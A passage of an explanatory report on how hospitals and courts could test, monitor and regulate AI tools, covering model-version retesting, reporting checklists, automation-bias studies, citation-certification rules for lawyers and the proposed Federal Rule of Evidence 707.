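Hospitals can copy good examples of silent and randomized trials, but they have fewer good examples of monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reviewed studies that repeatedly recommended named owners, feedback channels and rules for retiring a model, but it found little direct evidence of how organizations put these measures into practice.

A hospital can start with incident reports, which may be the only way to find rare disasters, but it also needs random checks to find errors that nobody noticed. When the model changes, the hospital should test the new version on a fixed set of questions. It needs about 750 graded answers from each version to detect a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% with 80% power. It could use fewer if it asked both versions the same questions and looked at where their answers differed.

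To do this, the hospital has to know that the model has changed. Agweyu and colleagues specified the release of GPT-4o that they used and warned that their results apply to that version. A hospital that builds its own tool on a purchased model can often choose which version it uses. A doctor who uses an app on her phone can't, so the company that makes the app would have to announce each change and, ideally, let hospitals test the new version before it replaces the old one.

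### What the reporting guidelines add

Other hospitals can learn from these studies only if researchers report them fully. Three reporting checklists cover most of the sequence. TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies that develop or evaluate language models, so it suits the silent trial. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues developed with 151 experts from 18 countries, covers the first small studies in live care. It has 27 items, 17 of them specific to AI. CONSORT-AI is for randomized trials and adds 11 items to the general checklist for them, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. These items require researchers to describe, among other things, how people interacted with the AI, what skills they needed and what went wrong when it erred, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.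 Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI.

*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked studies of kidney medicine against the TRIPOD-LLM checklist. The studies often omitted their prompts, which a hospital would need to repeat the test, and rarely discussed how the tool would work in practice.

The checklists also don't set a standard for how well a tool must perform, so a report on a dangerous tool can meet all 27 items of DECIDE-AI. They leave out some of what a hospital wants to know, too. DECIDE-AI dropped two items on cost, which many of its experts saw as a separate subject. DECIDE-AI is for decisions that affect real patients, so it doesn't cover a planted-error study with written cases, although its questions about users and safety would still be useful there.

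### Limiting over-reliance in the meantime

This testing will take years, and doctors are already using the tools. Researchers have tested a few ways to make them harder to mislead, but so far mostly on written cases.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, the Lahore group gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. The treatment group saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

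This is encouraging, and a hospital could add such a signal with little extra work for doctors. But the trial tested the reminder and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which of them helped. The benefit would also be smaller in practice. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each of them. With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the average gain would be about 0.8 points, minus any harm from false warnings. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot, because a person put them there. Models trained on similar material may well share a model's own mistakes and give them a green light, and a doctor who sees green will probably check less. Each recommendation would also require three extra model calls, and doctors would have to spend time on the warnings.

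A simpler measure is to make doctors decide before they see the advice. This gives them a judgement to defend and provides the data a hospital needs to calculate RAIR and RSR in daily use. It does not prevent over-reliance, though. The doctors in the CORA study answered every question first and still gave up about a third of their right answers when the tool was wrong. That study used examination questions, and because no group saw the advice first, it can't show how much the order helped. Deciding first also takes time on every question, and it does little for a doctor who is asking because she has no idea what the dose should be.

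A tool can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute breathing failure based on real patients. Some clinicians saw the AI's wrong predictions, while others instead saw a message that the model deferred to them. The table covers the conditions for which the predictions were withheld or would have been.

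| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Having the tool abstain removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as they did with wrong advice. Their diagnoses followed a similar pattern. When the tool abstained on pneumonia, some may have concluded that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that abstaining didn't mean that. In breathing failure, a missed treatment can be worse than an unnecessary one.

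The increase in missed treatments was about 13 percentage points among clinicians who had not used such tools in their practice and 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, which could explain the difference. Abstaining correctly was also easier in the experiment than it would be in practice, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. A tool in real use has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and language models often give wrong answers with high confidence.

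None of these three measures has been shown to work with real patients. Penda's coaching changed what clinicians did in real clinics, but it was meant to make them act on good alerts, not to help them reject bad ones.

### Who should pay, and who should compel

Hospitals have little incentive to test a tool their doctors already like. *The silent trial* recommends having a clinical expert who can find the money and argue for the project, along with enough patients, data storage and people who understand AI. Many hospitals don't have all of these. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write guidance for silent trials, told mivision she would like them to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine. Legislatures or hospital accreditors could require silent trials.

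Insurers could make payment depend on evidence, which Medicare did not do with computer-aided detection. Medicare already covers some treatments only for patients in an approved study, and it could cover AI the same way for a limited period while trials run. This would work for products that hospitals buy or bill for, but not for a chatbot that is free to doctors and funded by advertising. Hospitals have more influence than insurers over such a chatbot, since they can refuse to link to it from patients' records until the company supplies results.

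Independent assurance laboratories could test a tool once on behalf of many hospitals. A silent trial of 456 answers, with three physicians each spending ten minutes on every answer, takes 228 hours of their time. A large hospital can spare that time, but a rural one probably can't, and repeating the same work at a thousand hospitals would be wasteful. However, tools perform differently from place to place, so a laboratory's results may not hold at every hospital. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes local evidence of performance, fairness and safety as a major gap, and the updated sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different hospitals. Laboratories could do the time-consuming general tests and leave hospitals with a smaller check on their own patients.

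The laboratories would need cases that the models have not seen. Handler describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers changed multiple-choice questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". Leading models' accuracy fell sharply, in some cases by more than a third, though the questions required the same reasoning. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why a high score on familiar questions is hard to interpret. A public benchmark with hidden cases would have published scores and a published method, but secret questions.

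If the questions are secret, outsiders can't check whether they are fair, which was a reasonable complaint about the NYU comparison. The questions also don't stay hidden for long, because a company sees them when a laboratory sends them to its servers. The laboratory could let reviewers from outside the industry inspect the cases. It could also publish each set after using it and write a new one, but it would have to keep paying for new sets.

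Vendors could also be required to share usage data with hospitals or approved researchers. The logs could record the question, the answer, the model version and whether the doctor opened a source. OpenEvidence has already given the researchers behind the *JAMA* study access to its logs, so sharing on a large scale is possible. Companies will object that the logs reveal trade secrets, and doctors may type in details that identify a patient. Researchers could work on the data inside a secure system and export only totals. They could then measure how often doctors check an answer, rather than asking doctors to recall it.

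Most changes to a model don't call for a new trial. A retest on 750 questions takes days or weeks, and the hospital could keep using the old version until it is finished. This would limit delay, which is the strongest objection to compulsory testing. If every new model needed a trial of 99,000 patients, doctors would never have a current one, and patients would lose whatever benefit it brings. A new trial makes sense when the tool takes on a different task or reaches doctors in a different way, such as when a chatbot they consult becomes an alert that interrupts them. For easily checked, low-risk questions, the silent trial and monitoring may be enough.

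The cost of trials could also let large firms capture the testing system. They can pay for trials that would bankrupt a small competitor, so a rule requiring trials may protect them from better products. They may also fund the laboratories and help write the tests. Public money for trials and fees that rise with a company's revenue would help smaller firms. Laboratories could choose and pay the graders themselves and publish every result, even when a company wants to withdraw. Industry would still have influence, because many of the people who know how to test clinical AI have worked with the firms that make it. A laboratory might struggle to find staff if it excluded all of them, but it can at least keep them from grading their own products.

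## What testing would close the gap in law?

Companies can generally sell AI research tools to lawyers without anyone's approval. The United States has no equivalent of the FDA for legal products. The EU's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk, but normally not the same kind of tool when lawyers use it. Users are therefore left to judge whether a tool is reliable. Bar associations and courts tell lawyers to check a tool's output, but they seldom ask anyone to measure how often it is wrong.

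### The duties on lawyers

The American Bar Association writes model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. In July 2024 its Formal Opinion 512 explained how they apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state disciplinary authorities take such opinions seriously. A lawyer must reasonably understand what her tool can and can't do, and must check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. If the tool learns from what users type, she needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information, and a standard clause in her engagement letter is not enough. She must correct any false statements of law she has made to a court. If she bills by the hour, she can charge for time spent using the tool and reviewing its draft, but not for the hours it saved her.

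Opinion 512 also lets testing replace some of the checking. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if she has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. This amounts to a small validation study, but the opinion doesn't specify a sample size. A tool that summarized 20 out of 20 contracts correctly could still have an error rate as high as 14%.

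### What courts have added

Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. An order by Davis (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Texas, calls for a certification when someone has used AI to prepare a filing, and the court will assume that a filing without one involved no AI. Disclosure can help a judge decide which filings to check more closely, but it doesn't identify which ones contain errors. Now that research databases have AI built in, an honest lawyer may have to disclose it in nearly everything she files, which would leave the judge little basis for choosing which of her filings to check.

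Other courts require lawyers to certify their citations. The best-known rule, which Henderson (2026) calls unprecedented in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, applies from 1 January 2027 in the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court based in Denver. Anyone who signs a filing there certifies that a human has independently verified that the authorities exist, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the point it is cited for. The signature also certifies that the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical obligations. If it does not, the court can strike the filing or dismiss the appeal, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026).

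The September draft of the rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI, but the final version applies to every filing. This avoids disputes over what counts as AI and whether a lawyer used it. In an Ontario case, for example, a lawyer whose written argument contained seven fake quotations from real cases denied using AI. Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules* reports that since September 2026, Ontario lawyers have had to sign a statement that every authority in a written argument is genuine and supports the point it is cited for. The Supreme Court of Texas has provisionally approved a narrower rule, under which a signature certifies that citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, so a real case that doesn't support the argument could pass.

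The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeal court, rejected an AI certification in 2024 because it thought existing duties were enough. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that agenda papers for an October 2026 meeting of the federal civil rules committee took the same view of Rule 11, which already makes lawyers in federal trial courts answerable for what they sign. A recent Brooklyn case partly supports that view. Judge Margo Brodie held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, and that a lawyer had broken it by citing a case that AI had invented, but she imposed no sanction. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) explains that sanctions under the rule are discretionary and limited to what will deter repetition, and that another judge had already warned the lawyer.

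Judges in England and Wales have their own guidance on AI. The current version, the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), replaced one that was six months old and also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. The announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), stresses that judges are personally responsible for all material produced in their name. According to *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin on an update to the guidance, judges may find AI useful for summarizing long texts and for administration, but the guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis. This is stricter than anything American courts require of lawyers, which makes sense because no opponent checks a draft judgment. But summaries can also be wrong, and a judge who relies on one may never read a passage it left out.

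### Do the rules reduce errors?

Nobody has shown that any of these measures reduces errors. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* supports the rule but says its effect "remains unproven". Specific instructions might help a lawyer who would otherwise ask a chatbot to confirm its own citations. But reading the cases takes hours longer than signing, so some lawyers will sign without reading them.

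Fines alone are unlikely to change this much. If a careless lawyer has a 1% chance of paying the median fine of $3,000, the expected fine for skipping the checks is $30. Public embarrassment and a referral to the bar probably worry lawyers more. Demir notes that the number of cases keeps growing even though appellate courts now impose fines and make such referrals. This does not show that sanctions fail, because AI use has grown too and there might have been more errors without sanctions.

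Researchers could test whether the Tenth Circuit's rule reduces invented cases by drawing random filings from before and after January 2027 and looking up every citation. If 4% of filings contained an invented case before the rule and 2% did afterwards, they would need about 1,140 filings from each period to detect the change reliably. At 20 citations per filing and two minutes per citation, checking both sets would take about 1,520 hours, although software could do much of it. The study would also need filings from an appeal court without the rule, because better AI models could reduce invented cases everywhere.

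### What "check everything" costs

Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief without AI, including finding and reading 20 authorities. With AI, she needs four hours to instruct the tool and edit its draft, so she saves six hours before any checking. Looking up an authority takes two minutes, or 15 if she also reads enough to confirm that it supports the point. These figures are invented, and reading a long opinion can easily take an hour.

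| What she checks | Time for checking | Time saved overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 6 hours |
| That each authority exists | 40 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| That each exists and supports the point | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| The same, plus a two-hour search for missing authority | 7 hours | 1 hour lost |

The tool saves no time once the authorities take 18 minutes each to read, or once there are 24 of them at 15 minutes each. It may be worth using anyway if it improves the brief, as it did for the law students in the randomized trial. But a lawyer who bought it to save time will be tempted to stop after the first 40 minutes.

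She could instead read the five authorities her argument depends on and only look up the other 15. That takes an hour and 45 minutes and still saves her more than four hours. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it would not satisfy the Tenth Circuit, whose certification covers every authority. It also risks missing a misdescribed authority. If the tool misdescribes 1% of authorities, 18% of briefs with 20 authorities will contain at least one misdescription, and if it misdescribes 5%, 64% will.

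If a lawyer bills by the hour, the client pays for the checking, but if she charges a fixed fee, she pays for it herself. A public defender may not have time for it.

### Which errors checking finds

Citation checking works well against the kind of error that made *Mata v. Avianca* famous, and much less well against the others.

| Error | Found by looking up the citation? | Found by reading the cited case? |
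|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | Yes |
| False quotation from a real case | No | Yes, if she compares the words |
| Misstated holding | No | Usually |
| Case that a later court overruled | Often, if the database flags it | No |
| Controlling case that the tool missed | No | Only by luck |

People make some of these errors without AI. When the Fifth Circuit announced that it would not adopt an AI rule, its notice cited Rule 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns appeal forms in certain bankruptcy cases, instead of Rule 46(b)(1)(B) on attorney discipline. The National Law Review found no evidence that AI was to blame. Both rules exist, so checking only that the cited rule exists would not have caught the error.

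Software can do part of the reading, but not yet reliably. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), researchers put errors into 1,300 excerpts from briefs and tested how well different systems found them. The best system had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 68.8%. Misrepresented content was the hardest error for every system to detect, although it is the kind most likely to change the outcome of a case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns that lawyers may miss errors if they check only that a case exists or accept a model's explanation without checking it. It suggests that tools could be useful for separating easy citations from difficult ones. If such a tool could safely clear 12 of the 20 authorities in the example, the lawyer would have to read only eight, and would keep four of her six hours. To know whether the tool is safe, somebody would have to measure how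 many bad citations it clears.

### What validation would measure

A firm needs only a day or two to measure how often a research tool invents cases. If the firm looks up 300 citations from the tool's answers to questions from the firm's lawyers and finds every case, the tool probably invents fewer than 1% of its citations. At two minutes each, the lookups take ten hours.

To learn how often the 300 cited authorities support the tool's claims, two lawyers could read each one independently, which would take 150 hours. The lawyers should not know which product produced the answer. They should record partial support separately, because a case that supports a claim only in another state can be as dangerous as one that doesn't support it at all.

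Testing whether a tool misses authority has to start from the law rather than from the tool's answer. Researchers could take recent decisions that depended on one controlling case, write each question as a lawyer would have asked it before the decision, and count how often the tool finds the controlling case. They should also include questions for which no good authority exists.

None of this shows what lawyers do with the tool's answers. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign practising lawyers to write advice with or without the tool, give them a realistic amount of time, and count the errors left in the final work. They should also record relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of cases in which lawyers who start with the right answer keep it when the tool gives a wrong one. The studies of doctors suggest this share may be well below what lawyers expect of themselves. The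 results would be most useful for advice that never reaches a court, since no certification rule covers that advice.

### Why legal tools are hard to test

Lawyers can reasonably disagree about what a case stands for. A test can allow for this by having several lawyers mark each answer and counting it as wrong only if they all agree that it is wrong. Questions on which the lawyers disagree would still be useful, because a good tool's answers should indicate that the law is unsettled.

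Law also varies more from place to place than medicine does. A heart drug works much the same in Ohio and Louisiana, but the time limit for suing may differ. Testing 456 answers per state, the number in the hospital example, would require 22,800 answers across all fifty states for a single area of law. A national test will have to sample states, and a lawyer in a small state may find that nobody has tested AI advice on its law.

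Vendors can also make testing harder, because their subscription terms may restrict automated queries or the publication of results. Products also change often, so results soon go out of date. Large firms, courts and law libraries could use their buying power to insist on contracts that permit testing and require vendors to announce product changes.

### Benchmarks, filing checks and error reports

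An independent benchmark with hidden questions would make it harder for vendors to tune their products to the test. Such a benchmark is easier to keep current in law than in medicine, because courts publish new decisions every day. The organizers could write new questions each quarter and publish the old ones. Unlike Vals AI, they should not let companies withdraw before the results are published.

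Courts could automatically check citations when a lawyer files a document. Such a check would have found the six invented cases in *Mata* within minutes. Automatic checks are attractive because courts face more filings and more citations in each, as *Who Checks the Citations?* points out.

False alarms could be a problem. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 citations are bad, and that the software finds 8 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. About 20 of its 28 flags will be false. Some false flags are inevitable because public collections of decisions often lack the official page numbers. A court should therefore send the flags to the lawyer and allow a day to respond, instead of rejecting the filing. Lawyers may also treat a clean result as proof that the brief is sound, when the software has only confirmed that the cases exist.

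Error reporting would reveal problems that never lead to a court decision. Lawyers could confidentially report mistakes they caught before filing to their bar association, naming the tool but leaving out the client's details. English judges already have to report accidental disclosures of confidential information to AI tools, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Judicial guidance on AI*, and a similar channel could take reports of wrong answers. Twenty reports of the same missed statute would show a vendor what to fix, although reports don't give an error rate.

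Courts can encourage reporting by treating prompt correction leniently and by giving opponents a reason to speak up. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal court refused to make a lawyer who had cited fabricated authorities pay the other side, partly because the other side had not alerted the court to them. *Is this Citation on Point?* suggests that lawyers may eventually have a duty to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. Such a duty would catch more errors, but clients on both sides would pay for the same citations to be checked.

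### Proposed Rule 707

One proposal would require proof that an AI system is reliable, but only for evidence offered in court, not for lawyers' research. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on AI to use reliable methods, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no evidence rule directly prevents.

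Proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to AI output offered as evidence. For instance, a patient suing for malpractice might offer an AI diagnostic report concluding that the doctor had missed something. The patient would have to show that the report rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system had applied those methods reliably to the case. Good validation studies would make this much easier. A lawyer who used AI to find precedents for the same trial would not have to show anything about her tool, because a precedent is not evidence. The distinction makes some sense, since a judge can read a cited case herself but a jury can't look inside a diagnostic model.

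The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published the proposal for comment in August 2025 and received mixed responses. Civil liberties groups and the New York City Bar said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem to solve yet. According to The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, trial lawyers feared that the rule would cover surveillance footage and location data. Some commentators worried that poorer litigants could not afford the technical experts.

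In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for now and revised it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated" and requires a party to give notice before using such evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough. They have a point, because an expert may understand how a model works without knowing how often it is wrong.

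The rule is not in force and may never be. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it could not take effect for more than three years. When the committee heard from experts again in October, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.
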